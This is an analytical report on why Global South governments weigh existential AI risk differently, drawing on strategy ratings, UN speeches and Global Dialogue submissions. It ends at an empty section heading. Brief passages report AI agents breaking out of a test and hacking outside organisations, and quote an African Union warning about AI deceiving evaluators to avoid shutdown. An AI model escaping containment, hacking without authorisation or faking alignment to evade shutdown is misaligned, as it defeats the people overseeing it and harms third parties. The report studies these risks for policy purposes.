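# Why Global South governments may weigh existential risk from AI differently, and how advocates have tried to raise it

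## The risk, the countries and the question

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most advanced systems, which are the main concern. Most countries in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia have no such company, but their people would also suffer in any catastrophe. Since about 2023, researchers and advocates have asked how these countries' governments see the risk, whether they have good reason to see it differently from the American or British governments, and what could lead them to act on it.

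### The technology and the danger

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and analyse images, whereas a narrow system does a single job, such as playing chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in much the same way. Models lose the label as newer ones surpass them, so the frontier models of 2023 would not qualify today.

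In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poorer countries have more to lose from highly capable AI. They define it as AI that performs economically valuable cognitive tasks at or above human level and can pursue goals with little supervision, and they expected it in five to ten years. A year earlier, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) had set a higher threshold in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* Their systems would beat the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans, and have "strategic awareness", which roughly means understanding what power over people and events would let them do. Frontier models have since moved closer to both thresholds. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading frontier companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced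 drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of severe harm to human wellbeing on a global scale, and existential risk is its most extreme form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and whether those people could recover. A recession in one country is local and "endurable", genocide is local and "terminal", and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Under this scheme, a war fought with AI weapons that wiped out a single small state would be local, and so not existential. That distinction would make no practical difference to the state's government, which is responsible for that one population.

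Extinction is clear enough, but the other half of the definition is less so. Bostrom's later *Existential Risk* describes it as the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent might qualify, depending on how one understands that potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, concedes that the notion is not completely clear, and asks whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value, and with what kind of probabilities.

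Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, is one route to such an outcome. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses a looser definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An AI program that escaped its controls for a week and did modest damage would meet the UN panel's definition but not the stricter one. People could also cause a catastrophe with AI that obeys them perfectly, for instance by using it to develop a biological weapon.

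Concern was high in late 2026 because of events that summer. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no supervision, broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. By 2 December company leaders were again asking for limits, but there were no new laws, according to VandeHei and Allen's (2026) *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the US president, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour giant companies because start-ups cannot afford to follow them.

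### Whom "Global South" covers

"Global South" is a loose name for lower-income and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The term doesn't strictly follow geography, since all of India is north of the equator and rich Australia is south of it. Abungu and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, count more than 130 such countries. They acknowledge that each has a diverse society, but group them together because most share scarce capital, high poverty and inequality, recurring violent conflict, weak state institutions and lower levels of education.

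People who dislike the label disagree about what should replace it and which countries belong. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use "Global Majority" for countries in much the same regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities. This definition is based more on history and race than on income. They appear to include China, as the group's great exception in AI, whereas the 2024 paper leaves it out.

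Even papers that share a lead researcher can differ on whether Singapore belongs to the Global South. The 2023 paper names Singapore, with India and Brazil, among the Global South countries that could influence how dangerous AI gets built. The 2024 paper excludes Singapore, along with China, Hong Kong and Macau. Neither paper explains the change, but their different arguments probably account for it. The 2023 paper argues that some Global South countries have leverage, and including Singapore strengthens that case because it is rich and could host important data centres. The 2024 paper is about vulnerability, and Singapore has few of the vulnerabilities it describes.

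So any count of what "the Global South" thinks about AI depends on which countries are included. Among the first signatories of a September 2026 call for international oversight of frontier AI, Kenya and South Africa belong on any reading, Singapore belongs only on the 2023 reading, and the status of Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates is unclear. Regional labels are not much clearer. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, above a list that included Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which are also in Asia.

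The membership question matters more because the members want different things, and an argument that persuades India's government may not persuade Barbados's. India hosted the international AI summit of February 2026 and is buying computing hardware through a state programme, the IndiaAI Mission. It has some prospect of becoming a serious producer of AI, and a reason to worry about rules that would preserve the present order. Brazil has a market of more than 200 million people, which foreign AI companies would not want to lose. Kenya mostly uses models that others build, and its government worries about what foreign platforms do to Kenyan workers and Kenyan data. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and far less of a market to bargain with than Brazil. It is also the only one of the four not on the list of countries that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*.

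### What "weighing the risk differently" can mean

A government can weigh the risk differently because it thinks a catastrophe is less likely, has more urgent uses for the money, has less power to change the outcome, or defines the danger differently. A simple calculation helps separate these reasons. Suppose a finance ministry has a fixed budget. Spending it on AI safety work (testers, a regulator, diplomats who understand the subject) would lower the probability of a catastrophe by some small amount, Δp. If the catastrophe would cost the country L, the expected gain is Δp × L. Spending the budget on clinics instead would bring a gain of B, so clinics are the better choice whenever B is larger than Δp × L. No ministry decides this way in practice, but each of the four reasons changes a different part of the calculation.

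If a government believes the whole probability of catastrophe is tiny, it must also think Δp is tiny, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. Such doubt needs no explanation specific to the Global South, because specialists disagree too. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The natural response to a doubtful government is to offer evidence, such as incident reports, test results and access to people who can explain them. Doubters can still support action. In the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on African development, calls apocalyptic claims unproven but urges African governments to press the UN for mandatory incident reporting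 and independent testing of frontier models.

Urgent problems can make it harder for Global South governments to act on AI risk. Abungu and colleagues (2024) say that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already absorb much of these countries' attention and resources. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of official statements and strategies in Africa, describes a common view that AI safety is a luxury good that a state takes up after meeting basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in this view but object that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs are present harms, which no government can put off. That is a good reply for those harms but a weaker one for extinction, which a minister can still rank below this year's hospital budget. More proof of danger may not persuade such a minister much, but less expensive ways to act might. These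 could include testing that several countries share, training that outsiders fund, or a diplomatic position that requires little beyond a signature.

Power concerns the size of Δp for each dollar spent, and AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* gives figures from the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent. The panel also found that most countries lack the expertise even to assess frontier models, according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. A government might therefore accept every warning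 and still conclude that its own spending would change nothing.

Small countries face a further problem. Suppose a country of 50 million people lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only people alive today, it would save 50 of its own citizens in expectation, and about 8,000 people worldwide. More than 99 per cent of the benefit would go to foreigners. For Barbados, the same reduction would save less than a third of one domestic life in expectation. A government that puts its own citizens first will therefore tend to spend too little on a global danger, even if its estimate of the probability is sound. Showing that the country has more influence than it supposes, which is the argument of the 2023 paper, would answer this problem. So would a coalition in which many governments each pay a little and all of them gain.

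What goes into L depends on how people define AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan separate proximate safety, which covers near-term harms such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from structural safety, which covers longer-term dangers such as concentrated power and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. They note that Kenya's national strategy lists data colonialism, labour displacement and the power of platforms. The list reflects events such as the country's 2022 elections, when doctored audio clips and social media bots helped to amplify ethnic tensions. A Kenyan official and an American researcher who both say that AI is dangerous may have almost entirely different dangers in mind.

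The word "safety" can cover opposite policies. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South safety is closely tied to inclusion. He called responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power essential. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and customise, because the customised versions may have few guardrails.

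When a government defines existential risk differently, an advocate who responds with probability estimates will not address the disagreement. It makes more sense to start from a harm the government already worries about and show what it can lead to. Iluobe and Selvan, for example, argue that widespread disinformation weakens democratic accountability and oversight, which makes it easier for a few actors to concentrate power. The advocate may also find that the government is right, and that the list of dangers drawn up in California was incomplete.

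Outsiders often can't tell which of these explanations applies. A national AI strategy might cover fraud, bias and jobs but never mention loss of control. The ministers behind it may doubt the danger, believe in it but have no money to address it, think it is out of their hands, or mean something else by "risk". Iluobe and Selvan also caution that such documents record how governments present AI in public and are a poor measure of what governments go on to do.

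## What governments' strategies and speeches say about AI risk

Global South governments now talk about AI very often and about its dangers fairly often, but their strategies and speeches rarely mention loss of control. The evidence for this is reasonably good, but it is harder to show that richer governments differ, because the most detailed study of what governments have said covers only Africa.

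### African strategies and speeches

Iluobe and Selvan worked from two sets of documents. The first contains 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements from 2023 to 2026, by the African Union (AU) and ten states: Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco and Uganda. The second contains the AU's AI strategy and national strategies or policy frameworks. They say in their introduction that the second set covers twelve countries, but they list and rate thirteen. Uganda is only in the first set, and Senegal, Egypt, Benin and Mauritania are only in the second.

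They read each document in full and rated it by their own judgement. They had considered using software that sorts texts by topic, but decided that the statements were too few, and too varied in length, genre and language, for it to work reliably. They rated each strategy's tone as enthusiastic (AI is an opportunity), instrumental (AI is a development tool that needs managing) or cautious (AI calls for restraint). They also rated how strongly the strategy stressed development, how prominent safety and risk were, and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

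One analysis of government speeches sorts governments into three groups. Development Champions emphasize growth and pay little attention to risk. Governance Advocates put more weight on ethics and regulation, and Strategic Balancers combine large development ambitions with some substantive discussion of governance.

All thirteen national strategies scored high on development. Nigeria links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to become the continent's AI hub. Benin and Mauritania also scored high, despite having much less digital capacity. Morocco was the only government whose speeches scored below high on development; they were rated medium. Safety ratings varied far more than development ratings.

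| | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
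| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | No rating | No rating |
| Uganda | No rating | Low | Development Champion |

Nine countries have ratings for how prominent safety is in both their strategies and their speeches. Four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) gave it less prominence in speeches, and only South Africa gave it more. Ethiopia has the widest gap. Its strategy scored medium-high, but Iluobe and Selvan open their paper with a line from its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Governments are probably a little less concerned about safety than their strategies suggest, since an official can add a chapter on ethics without persuading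 anyone in the cabinet.

Iluobe and Selvan's central claim, about the kind of risk that governments discuss, rests on their distinction between proximate (near-term) and structural (longer-term) safety. It builds on older distinctions, such as one from 2019 between accidents or misuse and the ways AI changes incentives and the balance of power. Proximate harms include an attempt to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election, which OpenAI documented in 2025. A government can partly handle such harms through its own laws and regulators, but no country can manage the structural dangers alone. Iluobe and Selvan don't rank one kind above the other.

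When African governments mention AI safety, they nearly always mean protection from immediate harms: disinformation, data privacy violations, biased algorithms, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of structural safety. They think part of the reason is practical. A deepfake of a politician has an obvious victim, who may be a legislator, while few ministries would know what rules to draft against a gradual loss of human oversight.

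Readers can't easily check this finding. Iluobe and Selvan set out to distinguish proximate safety, structural safety and minimal engagement with either, but their published ratings give only a single score for the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management. Morocco's "high" rating could therefore reflect a long discussion of privacy or a short one of superintelligence. They write that Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI, but they quote nothing from its strategy to show which risks it covers.

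The finding also depends on where the line between proximate and structural risks falls. Iluobe and Selvan use Kenya's strategy, which raises concerns about data colonialism and the power of platforms, to illustrate how governments concentrate on proximate risks. But their definition of structural safety includes the concentration of power in a few corporations, and they also list technological dependency as a structural issue. Kenya's concerns fit that description quite well. If they count as structural, at least one major African strategy does discuss structural risk.

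The narrower worry, about AI systems that people cannot control, would still be missing. Iluobe and Selvan don't mention it when they describe Kenya's strategy or Nigeria's, though they credit Nigeria's with a formal framework for assessing risk and explicit risk categories. This narrower gap is probably real, and it matters more for existential risk.

The individual ratings deserve less confidence. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a strategy is medium or medium-high on safety. Iluobe and Selvan don't report the usual check, which is to have two people rate the same documents separately and see how often they agree. Ethiopia's ratings suggest that this check was needed. Iluobe and Selvan rate its strategy above South Africa's on safety, but in their discussion they group Ethiopia with the countries that care mostly about adoption, and South Africa with those that stress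 governance. They may have been thinking of the speeches, where Ethiopia scored low. The rating for institutional detail hardly separates the countries, since twelve of the thirteen got the same grade.

The sample is also limited to thirty-five statements from eleven sources, about three each, and Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions where AI was the main subject. Many of those were probably launches and investment events, where any government would sound positive. They also left out some material because of language and translation problems. On the other hand, most African states have no AI strategy, so the thirteen are among the continent's most engaged governments. Iluobe and Selvan infer that the rest probably pay even less attention to safety. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) came to a compatible view, that Africa lacks AI safety mechanisms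 of its own.

### What leaders told the United Nations

Iluobe and Selvan's documents run only to mid-2026, so they include little of the reaction to that summer's hacking incidents. That September, during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave these figures, which Global Issues reported in *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

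Many of the 135 leaders who raised AI must have come from the Global South. The UN has 193 member states, and Abungu and colleagues (2024) counted more than 130 Global South countries, which leaves about 63 others. Even if the leaders of all 63 raised AI, around 70 Global South leaders must have done so too.

The rise from three in 2017 is less impressive than it looks, because 2017 was five years before ChatGPT. Gill's figure also doesn't distinguish between concerns, so it would include both a leader who fears that AI will escape human control and one who fears that their country will never get any AI.

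The second fear was much more common in the speeches from that week collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). It quotes eleven governments from outside China and the Western AI powers, and none of the passages mentions loss of control or extinction. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, did not want the digital divide to turn into an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, made nearly the same point and connected AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also brought up minerals and wanted Africa to have a stake in writing the rules. India's S. Jaishankar defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

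The governments of Nigeria and Argentina objected to caution itself. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, speaking on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to what it could do for health, schools and farms. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed pre-emptive regulation on principle, arguing that it gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised limited liability for companies that operate AI agents.

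Pakistan came closest to engaging with the risk from frontier AI. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told a Security Council briefing that his government took calls to slow frontier development seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He seemed to accept the danger but distrust those who would control the slowdown.

Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a sentence or two from each speech, so a leader may have said more about risk. Even so, Nigeria's case shows why it is risky to rely on any single document. Iluobe and Selvan gave Nigeria's strategy the top safety rating, but the country's most prominent speech of 2026 dismissed much of the worry about AI as paranoia.

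Speakers also use the word "existential" to mean different things. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes African participants at a 2025 governance meeting stressing that inclusion was "not optional but existential". They meant the danger of being left out of AI development because they lacked computing power, skilled people and models that work in African languages. A search of the report for "existential" would therefore turn up a concern almost opposite to the one Bostrom had in mind.

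### Submissions to the Global Dialogue

The UN collected written views for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states that first met in Geneva in July 2026. An advocate who runs CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on catastrophic AI risk, searched 1,534 of the submissions for particular terms and published the results in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). "Cyber" appeared in 518, about a third. Biorisk, the danger of engineered diseases and similar threats, came up in 32. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" each appeared in 15, and "takeover" appeared in one.

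The essay argues for more advocacy, and low numbers support that argument. Its author admits the conflict of interest and tells readers to discount accordingly. The method is a bigger problem, because "cyber" matches cybersecurity, cybercrime and cyberattack, while "takeover" is just one of many ways to describe AI slipping out of human control. English search terms would also miss anything in Spanish or Arabic.

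A reader of the essay therefore used an AI model, Claude, to search every submission for loss of control, catastrophic misalignment and similar worries. It found them in 108, or 7 per cent. The essay's author replied that loss of control need not be existential, reviewed 64 submissions about AI pursuing its own goals, and judged that only about nine (0.6 per cent of the total) discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. Depending on the definition, the number of submissions about extreme risk could be one, about nine or 108, all well below 518.

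One of the 108 submissions came from the African Union. In the passage Claude extracted, the AU warned that AI could itself be the "bad actor", because of its "growing situational awareness and self-preservation tendency". It said AI might deceive people into labelling it safe, and so avoid a shutdown. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and it is one of the main ways they expect loss of control to happen. Two years earlier, the foreword to the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) described AI as a driving force for positive change that could help with health care, farming, education and finance. Somebody at the AU knew the argument about deception well enough to put it to the UN, which a reader would not guess from the strategies alone, though one submission doesn't prove that the 55 member governments share the worry.

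The consultation form may have reduced the number of respondents who raised loss of control. One question asked them to pick their priorities from themes that the General Assembly had already set, so anyone worried about loss of control had to fit that concern under a broader heading. The question appears in a joint reply from CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international digital rights coalition.

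People can also want strict limits on AI without using terms like "superintelligence". More than 200 submissions called for "red lines", meaning things that AI developers or users must never do. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, drew on UN human rights guidance to ask that the Dialogue work out how to implement moratoria on AI systems with unacceptable risks (GSA, 2026). A keyword search for extreme risks would probably miss that request, though a moratorium is a stronger measure than most governments have proposed.

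The count is a poor guide to governments' views in any case. Civil society sent the largest share of submissions, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, as Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, does not break the result down by income, so rich governments may have put capacity-building first too. Representatives of most Global South governments used the Dialogue's safety session to argue over power and capacity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*.

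Governments that don't mention existential risk from AI in public may still take it seriously in private. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a joint submission by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for red lines. They named no specific risk because they feared officials would dismiss the whole submission. Governments may hold back for similar reasons. The essay also cites Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, who said after the AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI because they see the idea as an American imperialist construct.

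Unfamiliarity is an equally plausible explanation. The author roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they have met in international forums don't know that serious people see a big problem.

### Experts' rankings and types of country

For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (2026), an applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts. Their main case was Latin America, and they used the AU's member states for comparison. The experts ranked military use of AI as the most severe catastrophic risk, followed by systemic risks to society, such as economic disruption and damage to the information people rely on. They seldom discussed catastrophe in isolation, and mostly connected it to slow, weak governance and a lack of democratic decision-making.

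A broad definition probably shaped that ranking. Ebner and colleagues call a risk catastrophic if the harm would be severe, irreversible or globally disruptive, and any one of these is enough. Their list includes mass disinformation and growing hostility between states as well as loss of control. An expert who ranked war first might doubt that AI could escape control, or might think war will come sooner. Experts' rankings are also an uncertain guide to what ministers think.

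The findings on Latin America mostly concern the region's ability to act. It has no common framework for AI governance, while African states have one through the AU. Ebner and colleagues also cite political uncertainty, fragmented institutions, scarce resources and dependence on foreign technology companies, and they conclude that binding regional agreements are unlikely in the short term. They recommend starting with soft law and joint statements about what the risks are. If the region's governments have not yet agreed on such a statement, the only positions on loss of control to describe are national ones.

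*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, classifies governments by capability and orientation. Capability combines infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and runs from weak to medium-high. Cai and Guan left out a "high" level because almost no Global South country comes near the United States or China in every area. Orientation is what a government mainly wants from AI policy, which they infer from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships.

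Cai and Guan classify most AU members, including Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal, as "development-first". These countries have low to medium capability and treat AI governance as a branch of development policy. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and the wider Association of Southeast Asian Nations are "rule-balancing". They prefer voluntary guidelines that let them avoid committing to American, European or Chinese rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are "sovereignty-shaping" because they have the markets or money to promote their own rules. The island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean are "external-embedding", as they mostly copy templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional organisations.

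This scheme explains much about how governments bargain, but it does not sort them by their views on catastrophic risk. Even its "safety" orientation refers to EU-style risk categories, human rights and data protection. Cai and Guan insist that putting development first "does not imply indifference to risk". They think a state with little capacity may reasonably judge that adopting expensive compliance rules too early would hold back innovation. They also expect many low-income countries to focus on how people use foreign models and to leave oversight of frontier models to others.

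The types predict attention to safety poorly. Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal share a type, but Iluobe and Selvan rated their strategies high, medium-high and low, respectively. Barbados fits even less well. As a small Caribbean state, it would be expected to adopt rules made elsewhere, yet in November 2026 its prime minister, Mia Mottley, co-hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN Secretary-General. Cai and Guan allow that states can move from one type to another, and perhaps Barbados has. A determined leader may also matter more than data centres in raising an alarm about AI.

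### Whether richer governments differ

Iluobe and Selvan did not rate any rich countries, and they acknowledge that Africa is not unique in putting adoption ahead of governance. Without ratings for countries such as Canada or Italy on the same scale, readers cannot tell whether a "low" rating for Zambia is unusual.

The limited evidence suggests that politicians in rich countries also neglect loss of control. In the United States, which builds most frontier AI, only 40 sitting members of Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. That was up from a handful in early 2023. The same essay reports that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda of the latest meeting of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. The G7 ministers' declaration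 covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of control.

The two rich Asian countries in Jahangir and Hendrix's collection did not stand out either. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss the technology's fundamental benefits, which is close to what Bangladesh asked for. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed to an existing international code of conduct for generative AI.

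The difference is clearer in governments' actions. Two rich countries, Finland and Norway, launched the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, although governments from several regions signed it. Some rich countries also pay specialists to study extreme risks. South Korea's AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models, told the Global Dialogue that regulation may come too late once some dangers pass a tipping point. Only one African country belongs to the international network of such institutes.

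A proper test would apply one rating scheme to strategies from both groups, score loss of control separately, and check that the raters agree. It would also need to distinguish wealth from having an AI industry. Norway, for example, is rich but has no frontier AI company. If its strategy covered loss of control as little as Kenya's does, poverty would be a weak explanation for the gap in Kenya's strategy, and the lack of a frontier AI company would be a better one. If Norway's strategy covered it much more, wealth and state capacity would be the first explanations to examine.

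## Economic priorities and limited state capacity

Poverty can make it harder for a government to work on AI safety. Money spent on safety can't also pay for clinics or power lines. Even a government that wants to act may have few people who could spend a safety budget well, and it may need those people for other work.

### The catch-up imperative

The catch-up imperative is the pressure on a poorer country to adopt technology fast to close its income gap. Iluobe and Selvan think this pressure shapes most of what African governments say about AI. In their view, low income makes these governments strongly averse to anything that might slow adoption.

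Developing economies are going through their weakest average growth in three decades, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Governments might normally borrow to invest, but The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026) describes a squeeze on their credit. It cites World Bank data showing that between 2022 and 2024, developing countries paid $741 billion more in principal and interest on foreign debt than they received in new financing, the largest gap in at least 50 years. The AI boom may be worsening the squeeze. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $194 billion from bonds in the first half of 2026, compared with about $108 billion in all of 2025, and pension funds that buy those bonds have less left to lend to governments.

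Foreign aid is falling too. It dropped by 6 per cent in 2024 and probably by another 9 to 17 per cent in 2025, according to Latif's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026). The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that governments have little room for expensive AI industrial policies but can still afford to adopt the technology.

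AI appeals to governments in this position because it might let them skip stages of development. Many people in Africa got a mobile phone without ever having a landline, so their countries never had to run a wire to every house. Policymakers hope AI will similarly make up for a shortage of experts, for instance by helping a nurse read a scan that now needs a specialist.

The comparison with phones only partly works. The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026) points out that a country can't buy AI capacity off the shelf, because it needs data centres, stable power and institutions to govern them. But the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that most countries only need to use and adapt AI, and that small models can run offline on a phone or answer questions by text message.

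Even basic phones need electricity, and in 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular supply. 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) reports that only 22 per cent of the region's primary schools have electricity. The two electricity figures are hard to reconcile, and may come from different years or definitions. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks common electricity.

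Building frontier models is out of reach for nearly all of these countries. The World Bank expects five American companies to invest about $775 billion in 2026, mostly in computing infrastructure for AI. That is more than Argentina's GDP and slightly more than the three-year debt gap of all developing countries.

Use of AI has spread much faster. Fewer than 5 per cent of formal firms in Kenya and Nigeria used it in 2022, but about 40 per cent did by 2025, roughly the same share as in the United States. However, the World Bank surveyed only formal firms with at least five employees, which leaves out the self-employed, who make up more than half of workers in poorer countries. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) reports that only 23 per cent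 of people in low-income countries use the internet. Together, these figures suggest that about one person in 600 in those countries was using ChatGPT.

Governments fear delay because of what happened with earlier technologies. Poorer countries got the steam engine about 80 years after richer ones, electricity about 40 years after, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. When the Industrial Revolution began, Britain was roughly four times as rich per person as India, and by the end of the twentieth century it was ten times as rich. The World Bank treats this wider gap as the result of missing a technology, though Britain also ruled India for much of that time. A minister who accepts the Bank's explanation will judge a safety rule mainly by how long it delays adoption, and secondarily by the cost of the regulator.

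### The case for putting development first

The World Bank's chief economist writes in the foreword to the 2026 report that developing countries should "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity, and worry instead about arriving late to another technological revolution. The Bank says the report doesn't necessarily reflect governments' views, although ministers from Nigeria and Morocco sat on its advisory panel.

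Some of AI's benefits are near-term, cheap and at least partly measured. Rori, an AI maths tutor used by text message in Ghana, produced nearly a year's worth of learning in eight months for about five dollars a student. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560 each. Poorer countries may also face less disruption to jobs, since generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. However, countries that export call-centre work and similar services could suffer badly.

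A defender of this position could add that each country should do what it does best. The United States has most of the frontier AI companies and a large share of the specialists, so money for AI safety is probably better spent there than in Malawi, where spending on malaria does more good. Growth would also help Malawi deal with AI later, because a richer state can hire more regulators. Poverty is already killing people, whereas experts disagree about whether AI will ever do so on a large scale. A minister can accept this argument without dismissing the danger from AI.

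But this division of labour only works if the rich world does its part. The World Bank doesn't argue that a catastrophe is unlikely, and it declines in its report to predict how far or how fast AI will advance. If the American and Chinese governments also leave the problem alone, the countries that relied on them will share the consequences.

The benefits should also be discounted somewhat. The World Bank concedes that it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI speeds up growth or improves services at scale. It cites a review of 9,762 studies of AI in health care, only 17 of which gave causal evidence that AI improved health, care or efficiency in places with few resources.

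The Bank's growth estimates also complicate the catch-up argument. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in developing countries, and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced economies. The lead in growth rates that lets poorer countries catch up therefore shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates continued, and ignoring population growth, the time needed to halve the income ratio between the two groups would rise from about 25 years to about 55. AI could be well worth adopting for developing countries and still slow their catch-up. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to wider adoption in advanced economies, which gives poorer countries a reason to adopt AI quickly.

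An opinion article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, *Nevarnosti prezgodnje avtomatizacije* ("The dangers of premature automation"), argues instead that the main risk for many developing economies is adopting AI before they have the infrastructure, institutions and alternative jobs to benefit from it. A state that keeps its public registers on paper, for example, will train its models on bad data. Danish, who works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, says governments face risks they may not know about if they act too quickly, and may get left behind if they act too slowly. Neither article bases its argument on extinction risk, but a government that accepted *Delo*'s argument would have an economic reason to adopt AI more slowly, which would remove some of the conflict between its economic priorities and safety.

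### Safety as a luxury good

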